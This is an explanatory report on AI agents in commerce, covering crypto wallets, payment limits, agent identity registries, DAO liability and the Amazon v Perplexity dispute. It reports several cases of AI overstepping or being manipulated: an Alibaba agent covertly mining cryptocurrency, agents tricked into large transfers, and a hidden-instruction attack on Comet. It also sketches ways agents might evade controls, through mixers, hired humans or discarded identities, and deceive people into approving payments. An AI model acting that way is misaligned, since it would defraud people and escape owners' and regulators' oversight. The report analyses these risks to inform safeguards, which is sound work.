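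This problem becomes more serious when one agent hands part of a job to another, which AP2's current specification doesn't cover. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that checking whether an account was authorised is not enough, because each important step in the chain must also stay within the user's mandate. If a holiday agent passes the hotel booking to a specialist agent, the user's signature doesn't show whether the specialist was told about the beach.

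Mandates also keep each purchase separate. If an agent bought the wrong boots for fifty users at fifty shops, each shop would see one valid order. The agent's provider might notice the pattern from complaints, but the next user would have no public record of these mistakes to check.

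## Agents with cryptocurrency wallets: where limits are hardest to enforce

A payment mandate limits an agent because a bank or card network can refuse a payment that breaks it. When an agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no company that can refuse. The computers that run a blockchain check that a payment has a valid signature and that the address has enough money, but not who signed or why.

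### Who holds the key

Each ordinary blockchain address has a private key, a secret number used to sign payments. Anyone who has the key can move the money, so control depends on where the key is kept. In a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key and makes payments on request, and can therefore refuse them. A developer can instead put the key on the server where the agent runs, and may keep a copy. A multi-signature wallet, or multisig, has several keys and releases money only when enough of the holders sign, for instance the agent and one person.

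Some developers want only the agent to have the key to its wallet. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes running agents on sealed hardware that can prove it has not exposed the private keys inside. If the developer keeps no copy of the keys and has no other way to access the wallet, the agent controls its money in a fairly strict sense.

Nobody can cancel an ordinary private key the way a bank cancels a lost card. If someone steals a copy, the owner has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it. A wallet can also be a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold and send money by itself. The owner can then keep a master key, give the agent a more limited one and revoke it later.

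Having a wallet's key is different from owning the money in it. A thief with a copied key can spend the money, but a court could still order the thief to return it. An agent can also spend the money, but Cowen and Pearson point out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that an agent cannot legally own it. The owner is probably whoever funded the wallet or deployed the agent.

### Who controlled Truth Terminal's money

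The best-known AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it in 2024 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on his conversations with Claude Opus. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

In October 2024 an anonymous account sent the bot a link to GOAT, a new joke cryptocurrency based on an obscene meme that the bot often posted about. Other people then gave it large amounts of GOAT, hoping it would promote the coin. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, reports that the bot became a millionaire when the price reached 52 cents, because it held about 1.93 million tokens. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*, gives both $50 million and $66 million as the peak value of its holdings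 in 2025.

Ayrey controlled the money. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that he said so in October 2024, and that he planned to transfer the wallet to a legal entity. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its funds. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. It couldn't post without him either. Ayrey told Walker that he asked the bot several times whether it endorsed GOAT, and approved the post once every answer was yes.

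CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that Ayrey announced in November 2024 that the funds were moving to a multisig wallet. When the project sold its holdings of another coin, Fartcoin, Ayrey said a condition of the sale was that the tokens be "held responsibly", Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. Ayrey has also set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that would own the wallets until the law lets AIs own property.

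A court could therefore have ordered Ayrey to hand over the money. The legal position would have been much the same if he had kept it in a bank.

Traders cared a lot about whether the bot was really an AI. GOAT fell nearly 60%, to 21 cents, on 21 October 2024, after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts made some of them suspect that a human had written it. At that price, 1.93 million tokens were worth about $405,000. The coin recovered and its total value passed $1 billion, but by October 2025 it was around $80 million. A spending limit on the bot's wallet would not have helped people who bought near the top, because they paid other traders and the bot influenced them through posts that Ayrey had approved.

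### Four properties of blockchains

Other agents have had more direct access to money, and some have lost large sums. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000. A cap on each payment would have prevented most of each loss.

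Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency also allows kinds of harm that ordinary money doesn't. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme and publishes the contract on a blockchain.

With ordinary money, a bank could freeze the scheme's account, or a government could order the bank to. Blockchains were designed to avoid control by any single institution, which the paper calls sovereignty. Nobody can block the scheme's payments on a blockchain without controlling most of the computers that run the network.

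Blockchains are also immutable, meaning that nobody can normally alter or delete their contents. A victim can't get a payment reversed, and neither can an agent's owner after a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's. The pyramid scheme may keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped running. Sovereignty and immutability together produce autonomy, the first of the paper's three new routes to harm.

The second route is anonymity, which comes from using addresses in place of names. Investigators can see every payment into the scheme without learning who wrote the contract, so they may not know which agent to shut down. As with x402 payments, they may not even know that an agent was involved.

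The third, automaticity, comes from what the paper calls trustless transactions. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it once a condition is met, so a supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer. This helps honest traders, but it may help criminals even more, because they don't trust each other and can't sue each other. The agent could offer a reward for a cyberattack, and the contract would pay the attacker, who might never know that an AI had made the offer.

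These properties have exceptions, which Marino and Juels acknowledge. Ethereum's users have reversed transactions at least once, and some smart contracts include a way to stop them. The public record of payments can also help investigators identify people. Critics could add that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, committed by agents instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale, make mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. Those are good reasons to expect more harm, but weaker evidence that the harm is new in kind, since a human fraudster can already publish a pyramid scheme that nobody can delete.

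### The proposed safeguards

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before release for a tendency to create scams, hide payments or trade on illegal markets. They would also test models that nobody plans to give a wallet, because a capable agent might work out how to get one. They mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to.

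For agents that have wallets, the paper suggests spending limits, multisig wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions, and kill switches for smart contracts. Wallet companies and exchanges could monitor known agents' accounts and check other accounts for signs of agents. A platform could ask a person to approve an unusual payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The paper warns that agents might deceive people into approving payments without checking them properly.

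Several of these measures depend on the cooperation of the person or agent that sets up the payment. An agent that writes a smart contract to defraud people has no reason to include a kill switch. Testing and monitoring don't need its cooperation, so they matter more for agents that are trying to do harm.

### Limits that still work

A smart-contract wallet can enforce a spending cap in its code. If the owner limits the agent's key to $50 a day, the network will reject a $60 payment even if an attacker has complete control of the agent. This works only if the agent has no access to the owner's master key, which it could use to raise its own limit.

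A dollar cap is easiest to enforce on stablecoins. For a coin whose price moves, the wallet needs an outside source of prices, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. A cap on the number of tokens avoids this problem but can become far too loose if the price rises. For example, a cap of 10,000 GOAT tokens limits spending to $2,100 when the token trades at 21 cents, but to $5,200 when it trades at 52 cents.

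Stablecoin issuers can block an address or freeze the coins in it. Because x402 payments are normally in stablecoins, agents that pay through x402 are easier to stop than Marino and Juels's general account of blockchains suggests. But an issuer can freeze only its own coins. If an agent has $10,000 in a stablecoin and $10,000 in ether, the issuer can freeze only the stablecoin, and only if it acts before the agent exchanges it for ether. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these powers.

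Identity checks are the other main control. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers. An agent could look for an exchange with lax checks, use a mixer (a service that combines many people's payments to hide where each one came from), or, as Cowen and Pearson point out, pay a person to open an account for it. An agent that buys only from sellers who accept stablecoins may not need an exchange at all.

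How much weak enforcement matters depends on what agents have to buy. Cowen and Pearson argue that humans sell computing power, hardware and energy for human money, through channels that authorities can monitor. An agent would also find it hard to spend secretly earned money on most other things, such as property.

Xu wants to remove that dependence. In his proposed economy, owners of computer chips offer them on a blockchain, and agents bid for them with money they have earned and hold in their own wallets. Anyone who can generate a pair of keys can take part, with no legal identity or human sponsor. Smart contracts replace courts by holding the buyer's payment until the seller proves the work is complete.

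This could work for a calculation, because software can check the proof, but not for the hiking boots in the previous section, because a smart contract can't tell whether boots are waterproof. Xu would also have agents put up their reputation as collateral, so that defaulting would leave them with a bad record. But an agent could escape that record by abandoning its identity and instantly creating another, unless good reputations took so long to earn that starting again wasn't worthwhile.

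Agents are likely to test such arrangements in cryptocurrency markets before using them with banks. Gong explains that before a bank can deal with software, it has to identify its customer, screen for money laundering and decide who is liable. In decentralised finance, a program needs only a blockchain address to use the smart contracts that provide services such as lending and trading.

### Restricting access to payments

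In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues proposed stricter control of agents' access to payment systems. They worry that agents could accumulate wealth faster than regulators can respond, either on a criminal's instructions or, in future, on their own initiative. They say existing payment protocols don't deal with this, because the protocols mostly standardise how agents pay.

Agents would have to meet compliance requirements before they could make transactions, and could make only certain kinds. Financial firms would have agreed procedures for freezing accounts known to be associated with rogue agents. (The same authors also propose an identifier for agents, which the next section describes.)

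An agent shut out of banks and card networks may turn to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight and no way to reverse a payment. For many agents this risk is small. A shopping agent can't switch to cryptocurrency if the seller accepts only cards. An agent that needs only data and computing time could switch much more easily, and an agent trying to avoid human control might need little else.

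Hadfield and colleagues think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly. They suggest that developers start by training agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it.

Such training would help in a case like the Alibaba agent, where no human had asked for any cryptocurrency. It would not help in the pyramid scheme Marino and Juels describe, because the owner had told the agent to increase its holdings. The rule would help there only if permission had to cover a particular purpose and amount, as a payment mandate does.

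Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it further, as Ayrey did with Llama, and remove the refusals. A refusal rule could still have a large effect if the main developers adopted it, since most people use these developers' models as supplied.

### Would the rules catch only the law-abiding?

Cowen and Pearson, writing the same month, asked what to do about "untethered" agents, whose acts nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. They explore requiring such agents to hold capital, and enforcing this by making companies liable if they deal with an unregistered agent. They cite the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who likens such an agent to a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away. But they concede that agents could still use private hardware or stolen credentials, so the system would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

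James Broughel discusses this problem in a reply to their essay, writing that "compliance costs fall only on the compliant." If fully untethered agents become common, he expects them to be mostly beyond the reach of such policies. His point applies equally to the restrictions that Hadfield and colleagues want.

He doesn't think this is a reason to give up. Criminals open bank accounts with false identities and hide behind shell companies, but governments keep the rules because they improve behaviour overall. The losses so far support his view. Lobstar Wilde made a mistake and AIxbt was tricked, and neither loss depended on an owner trying to evade the law. A rule that made careful owners set a payment cap would have reduced both losses, even if every criminal ignored it.

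Broughel defends putting pressure on the companies that agents depend on, provided the rules are public and set by law. From 2013 to 2017, in Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department pushed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. He thinks the mistake was to target lawful businesses through informal pressure. Freezing accounts raises the same concern. Agents are hard to tell from ordinary scripts, so some freezes will hit honest businesses, which will need a way to appeal.

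He also suggests that computing and payment companies collect a small fee on every agent transaction, which would cost normal users little but make large-scale abuse expensive. A one-cent fee would have raised the estimated cost of faking the 136.7 million x402 payments described earlier from about $356,000 to $1.7 million. But most x402 payments are for less than ten cents, so the fee would add more than 10% to most purchases.

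### Ooki DAO: suing a project with no owner

Some projects have tried to avoid the law by having no owner to sue. In 2019 Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, began running smart contracts that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for such trading, and it advertised its lack of identity checks as an advantage.

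According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner* (2022), the company held administrator keys that let it change the contracts, pause trading and move users' funds, and it paused trading several times after reported thefts. These contracts were therefore much easier to stop than the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine.

In August 2021 bZeroX gave the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions with digital tokens. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO. Kistner told users on a public call that if regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

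The CFTC considered people who voted their tokens to run a business to have formed an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose but no charter. Members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts. Bean and Kistner had kept voting, so they were liable for what the DAO did. They were also liable for the company's earlier violations because they had controlled it. Together they agreed to pay $250,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

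The CFTC also sued the DAO itself in a federal court in California. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and gave notice in an online forum, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). The judge agreed that the DAO had received notice, but wanted the CFTC to also serve at least one token holder. Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023) reports that he chose Bean and Kistner, whose names the CFTC already knew.

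Nobody appeared in court for the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. In June 2023 the court ruled that the DAO was a "person" under US commodities law and had broken that law. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. The court also ordered the DAO and the companies that hosted its website to take the site down. Removing a website makes smart contracts harder for ordinary customers to find and use, although it doesn't delete them from the blockchain.

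The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because the DAO offered no defence. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger had also dissented when the agency brought the case. In her published statement, she agreed that a DAO has to follow the law but objected to making people liable solely because they had voted. A person with a few tokens who voted once on a minor proposal could be in the same legal position as a founder.

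The ruling suggests that handing a wallet to software or to a crowd won't protect people who still direct what happens to the money. Someone who approves an agent's payments, or votes on its plans, is in a position like Bean and Kistner's. The case is weaker against a developer who releases an agent, keeps no key and never deals with it again. The CFTC treated people as members because they voted, so on that theory a founder who had left in August 2021 would not have been liable for what the DAO did afterwards. A victim of the abandoned agent would have to find out who released it, then argue that releasing it was careless. Even without knowing who released the agent, a court might be able to stop it by ordering the company hosting it to shut it down.

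## The pseudonymous agent identifier: a licence plate for software

The victim of an abandoned agent has to work out who released it, perhaps with only a blockchain address to go on. The search would be much shorter if the agent carried an identifier already linked to a person or company. Cars have had such a system for over a century. A licence plate doesn't show the driver's name, but after an accident the police can look up the registered owner.

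### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for agent identifiers. It is modelled partly on aircraft tail numbers, which link a particular plane to its maintenance records and past incidents. The paper proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation, made up of a user and everything that has happened in the chat so far. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

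Each ID would contain an identifier (a unique string of characters) and attributes (facts about the instance). Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Under their suggested rules for copies, a new chat gets a new ID and a reopened chat keeps its old one. If the user asks for a second answer and then continues both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A user can get around these rules by pasting an old conversation into a new chat.

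In their example of an investigation, an agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the ancestor links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mostly save time. A fraudster could also run sub-agents without IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect their calls.

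A stranger who receives an agent's ID needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. The third requires linking the ID to the agent's messages, or a fraudster could copy an honest agent's ID the way car thieves copy licence plates. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated information. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card.

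### The workshop's design

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met for a two-day workshop on infrastructure for agents. The Center for AI Safety ran it with Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield and colleagues describe the identifier the participants designed. It hides the principal's name until someone has a good reason to learn it.

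The agent first registers with a third party, the registry, which records the person or company responsible for it. The registry then issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". "Pairwise" means that the agent has a different pseudonym for each counterparty. Some login systems already work this way. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, gives this as one method:

pseudonym = hash(counterparty, account, secret)

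The hash turns its inputs into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A bookshop sees the same code whenever the agent returns, so it can remember a good or bad customer. A pharmacy sees a different code, and the two shops can't match them without the secret, which the registry keeps. (If both shops deliver to the same address, they can match the customer that way.)

The registry also holds an agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to include a "bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. The profile would also name the principal and state what the agent may do and who approved it. Other fields, such as a short description of the agent's goal, would depend on the industry.

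Counterparties choose how much to check. A café selling a $4 coffee could ignore identity. A bookshop might confirm only that the pseudonym exists, and a dealer selling a $30,000 car could ask whether the agent has authority to spend that much. Hadfield and colleagues would require more for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process of law if the agent caused harm.

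The design needs no new law or government agency, because companies could build it from existing and proposed standards. Blycha and colleagues want a more formal system in which an independent registry records AI systems as legal objects, each linked to an identified legal person.

### Tracing a sale that went wrong

Suppose a phone repair shop buys 200 batteries from an agent for $6,000 and pays in stablecoins. Before paying, the shop's software confirms with the registry that the agent's pseudonym is valid. It asks the agent to sign a random number with its private key, to check that the agent hasn't just copied the identifier. It also checks the profile, which permits the agent to sell goods worth up to $10,000.

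When the batteries don't arrive, the shop has the pseudonym, the signed offer and a record of the payment, but no name. It has to go to court to get the name, because if the registry gave out names on request, any shop could unmask a customer by inventing a complaint. In the United States, the shop could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the registry. The escrow holder then releases the name of the principal, a company called Harbour Parts, and the shop can sue it like any other supplier that took the money and sent nothing.

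Hadfield and colleagues don't specify the procedure, and its cost would determine who could use it. If the court order costs $3,000 in legal fees, that is half the value of this claim, and nobody would pay that over a $180 pair of boots. A registry could offer a cheaper first step, such as forwarding the complaint to the principal and seeking permission to reveal the name only if the principal doesn't reply.

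Suppose Harbour Parts' agent had forked into ten copies, and each had cheated a different shop. If all ten use one registration, every shop can still reach the company. But it is harder to tell which copy made which promise, and the registry can't suspend one faulty copy without suspending the other nine. Under the rules Chan and colleagues suggest, each copy would have its own ID linked to the original, so the registry could find all ten from one complaint.

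The copies also need separate records of their authority. Otsuka and colleagues explain that an agent should never delegate more authority than it has, and that no standard in use can verify a chain of several delegations. Even with a verified chain, sub-agents could together exceed the original agent's spending limit, since each could receive the full limit.

A copy that leaves the company causes more trouble. If a departing employee takes the agent with its private key and runs it at home, its signatures are valid and the registry will link them to Harbour Parts, which knows nothing about the sale. Keeping the key in a chip that signs messages without revealing the key would prevent this. The employee's copy of the software couldn't sign, and a careful shop would refuse to deal with it. Chan and colleagues expect some thefts to succeed. They want everyone who can see an ID to learn when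 someone has compromised it, and they warn investigators against treating an ID as conclusive.

In a third version of the story, the seller registered under a false name. If he used a stolen passport, the registration leads only to the passport's owner, who may be sued over batteries she never sold. He could also have paid a student $200 to register for him. The student is real and agreed to be responsible, but probably doesn't have $6,000.

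The pseudonym is therefore only as good as the registry's checks, and a registry that competes for customers has a reason to make signing up easy. One remedy would be to show counterparties how thoroughly the registry checked each principal. Another would be to make the registry pay when it accepts an obviously false document. Counterparties could also stop accepting identifiers from careless registries, as browser makers have done with companies that issue security certificates to websites. Google's Chrome, for example, stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

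A registry may add little when the company behind an agent is easy to find without one, as OpenAI was after the 2026 Hugging Face breach. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI that November over its safeguards. A registry would be more useful against operators that are small, distant or hiding. But those who are hiding have the most reason to register falsely, or to avoid registration and trade in cryptocurrency.

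### What exists already

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in a company's directory, alongside employee accounts. An administrator can see which agents exist, control what each can open, and switch one off. At Harbour Parts, these entries could show which of the ten copies sold the batteries. They wouldn't help the repair shop, which can't search another company's directory.

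ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, takes the opposite approach and makes its registry public. To register an agent, the owner creates a token that links to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. Companion registries store customers' ratings and the results of independent checks. The owner needs a blockchain address but not a legal name, so the repair shop could read the agent's whole history without learning whom to sue. The ratings can also mislead, because a fraudster can post praise from wallets they control or buy the token of an agent with a good record.

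The workshop's design would combine a registry that outsiders can use with a legal person they can reach. Official standards are at an early stage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper on agent identity by April 2026, with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. NIST's AI centre had also started a standards initiative for agents in February.

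Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only one, SPIFFE together with related work on the same problem, as ready for use. SPIFFE gives running programs short-lived certificates. It can distinguish thousands of copies of an agent as they run, but doesn't cover what each is allowed to do. Commercial products fill some of the gaps, but they use incompatible formats, so one company may not recognise an agent that another has verified.

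### What a credential can prove about behaviour

A SPIFFE certificate can prove that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, this authenticates "the container and not the content". An identifier from the workshop's registry could also prove that a particular principal registered the agent and authorised it to sell batteries, and that whoever signed the offer had the agent's key.

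None of this proves that the agent will keep its promises. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and an agent's credentials remain valid even if hidden instructions redirect it in the middle of a deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could search an agent's recent messages for signs of hijacking and attach a certificate if it found none. But the third party would have to read the whole conversation, which might reveal the user's medical problems or salary.

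A record of past deals is some evidence. Suppose each of an agent's sales has the same independent chance, *p*, of going wrong. The chance that *n* sales in a row all go well is then:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that fails in 0.3% of sales has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 sales without a failure. An agent with a clean record that long is therefore unlikely to fail in more than about three sales per thousand. After only 100 clean sales, the limit is about three per hundred.

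The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same, so the record may be worth little after a change of model or instructions. Keeping a record for an AI actor through such changes is the problem of thick identity, which a later section discusses. The calculation also assumes that sales go wrong at random, but a fraudster can make 1,000 honest sales at $5 each to earn the trust needed for one dishonest sale at $6,000.

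The workshop also considered "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI companies would disclose how their models behave in actual use. These might include how often a model cheated or users got around its safeguards. If an agent's profile listed its model, a counterparty could look up the card. That would help when an agent is too new to have a record, but a model's average behaviour is weak evidence about an agent whose owner has told it to cheat.

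### Amazon v Perplexity: must a shopping agent identify itself?

All these uses depend on agents showing their identifiers, but a seller may use an identifier mainly to keep agents out. This was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require such agents to identify themselves.

A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the browser. Comet's string was the same as Chrome's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity within 24 hours released an update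 that evaded it. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon knew which customer was logged in, but couldn't tell whether a person or a program was clicking. It wanted to know partly for security. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email. Amazon also has a commercial reason, because an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

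Amazon's March 2026 injunction against the assistant rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was therefore the user, not Perplexity, who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

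In the latest ruling, on 10 September 2026, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its August decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Neither ruling settles whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. The August decision covers only what counts as "access" under the two computer laws and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

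Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A day earlier it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself either. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

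Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case alongside McCarthy, worries that enforcing such terms could expose people to serious liability by accident if they had to research their permission to visit every website. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon stated so clearly.

Educated Guesswork objects more broadly, pointing out that other browsers, including Vivaldi and often Brave, also present themselves as Chrome because websites sometimes disable features for browsers they don't recognise. It adds that if a site can use its terms to dictate which software its visitors run, it could also ban ad blockers.

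A pseudonymous identifier would have shown Amazon that an accountable agent was present, which a user-agent string can't do because any program can copy one. It would also have made the agent easy to block, so Perplexity would have had the same reason to refuse it. Agents are more likely to identify themselves if they get something in return. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could let unidentified agents in but limit how fast they act. This works only if the site treats identified agents better, and Amazon seems to want the power to refuse them too.

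### Privacy, friction and exclusion

Pseudonyms hide the principal from shops but not from the registry. If shops check each agent with the registry before a sale, the registry also learns which agents deal with which shops, and when. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal the database linking IDs to users, or governments could demand it. Splitting the data between a registry and an escrow holder makes a single theft less damaging, but a government with power over both could still obtain everything.

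The registry would learn less if it gave each agent a signed certificate that shops could check for themselves. But shops might not find out promptly that the registry had suspended an agent. If certificates last an hour, a suspended agent might keep trading for most of that hour.

Privacy also conflicts with spending limits. A single limit on all of an operator's copies needs an identifier that every platform recognises, but pairwise pseudonyms give each platform a different one. The registry could add up the purchases, but only by collecting the record that the pseudonyms were meant to avoid. The bank or card company sees the payments anyway, so it would usually be a better place to enforce the limit. An operator that uses several banks, or holds the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallets, would still escape the limit.

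Checking identities also takes time and effort. A message from London to New York and back takes about 70 milliseconds, so an agent that exists for only 20 milliseconds would be gone before a distant registry could reply. Its parent would have to issue the identifier, using authority the registry had granted beforehand. People who don't use agents would also have to prove to websites more often that they are human.

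Some people would be unable to register. Chan and colleagues worry that a requirement to show an ID could lock out people who run agents on their own computers, or force them to use a large AI company. They point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites automatically, but it checks only that the applicant controls the web address. A registry that has to name a responsible person needs to check documents, which costs more and excludes people who have none. Chan and colleagues also fear that services would use personal information attached to IDs to rank users, and would unfairly refuse some because others like them had committed fraud.

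These costs are hard to justify when an agent pays in advance for something cheap, because the seller has little to lose. An identifier is easier to justify when the agent takes money before delivering, moves large sums or contacts strangers. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with IDs, with large financial transactions among the first candidates, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access to services. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. That would make fraud harder, but it would also make the registry's mistakes much more harmful. If the registry wrongly suspended a trader's agent, the trader could not use it to buy or sell anywhere until the registry corrected the error.

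## The Legal Context Protocol: attaching a law and a forum to a transaction

A cheated buyer can use a registry to find out which company is behind an agent, but that company may be in another country. The buyer then needs to know which country's law applies, who can decide the case, and whether anyone can make the company pay. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol. It gives sellers a standard place to publish their terms, including the law and forum for disputes, so that an agent can read them before it pays.

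### One purchase, four countries

Suppose a coffee roaster in Hamburg uses an AI agent to buy beans. A company in Singapore operates the agent on a server in Virginia. The agent pays €30,000 to an exporter in Brazil, which sells through its own agent, and the beans arrive mouldy.

A German court would apply the Rome I Regulation, the European Union's rules on which law governs a contract. The roaster and the exporter can choose a law, even one from a country with no link to the sale. If they haven't, a sale of goods normally comes under the law of the country where the seller has its head office, here Brazil. Much of the answer would come from a United Nations convention on international sales, which Germany and Brazil have both joined and which applies between businesses unless they exclude it.

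A Brazilian court would apply its own rules, which traditionally select the law of the country where the party who made the offer resides. If two agents have exchanged a dozen offers in a second, someone will have to search the logs to see which agent's offer the other accepted.

Rome I has separate rules for consumers. Say a Hamburg resident's agent buys a hammock from a Brazilian online shop. If the shop directs its business at Germany, for instance by advertising there, German law applies unless the contract names another. Even then, the buyer keeps the protections that German law doesn't let consumers sign away. If the shop doesn't direct its business at Germany, the ordinary rules apply. Having a website that people in Germany can open doesn't count as directing business there. An agent that searches worldwide for the cheapest hammock is more likely than its user to buy from a shop that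 doesn't target Germany, so the user could lose these protections without noticing.

The server's location in Virginia doesn't affect any of this. Under Rome I, the governing law depends on where the parties are based, and the preamble to the EU's directive on electronic commerce says that the location of the machines behind a company's website doesn't determine where the company is established. The server would matter if the roaster needed the agent's logs, because a court in Virginia could order the hosting company to produce them. Singapore matters mainly to the roaster's separate contract with the agent's operator. Because that contract is for services, Singapore law would apply unless the contract named another.

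Rome I also doesn't cover whether an agent can bind its principal to a third party. If a court treated the software as a legal agent, which DeMott warns against, it would have to look outside Rome I for the law that decides whether the roaster was bound.

### A court with power and assets to seize

A German court can apply Brazilian law, but it still needs personal jurisdiction over the exporter, which the buyer's address alone doesn't provide. The court might have jurisdiction if the exporter had to deliver in Germany, or if the exporter has property there and the case has enough of a link to Germany. The hammock buyer, by contrast, can sue at home under EU rules if the shop directed its business at Germany.

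A German judgment isn't enough to collect the money either, because the exporter's bank account and warehouse are in Brazil, where the judgment has no force until the Superior Court of Justice recognises it. An arbitrator's award needs the same recognition, but it falls under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign award only on limited grounds, such as an unfair hearing or the lack of a valid agreement to arbitrate. The treaty covers more than 170 countries, according to the Legal Context Protocol's documentation.

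Two months before the launch, the heads of Integra Ledger and the AAA argued for a legal layer in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026). They point out that obligations such as supplying sound goods outlast the payment, which is over in a moment. Agents that only exchange payments leave no agreed record of those obligations or of the law that governs them.

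### What an agent can read

Each seller puts a small file called legal-context.json at a fixed location on its website. The core of the Legal Context Protocol's specification, *The Standard*, requires only one entry in the file, a link to the seller's terms. The terms must be a separate document, in any format, that the agent can download. Sellers don't need a blockchain or any other special technology.

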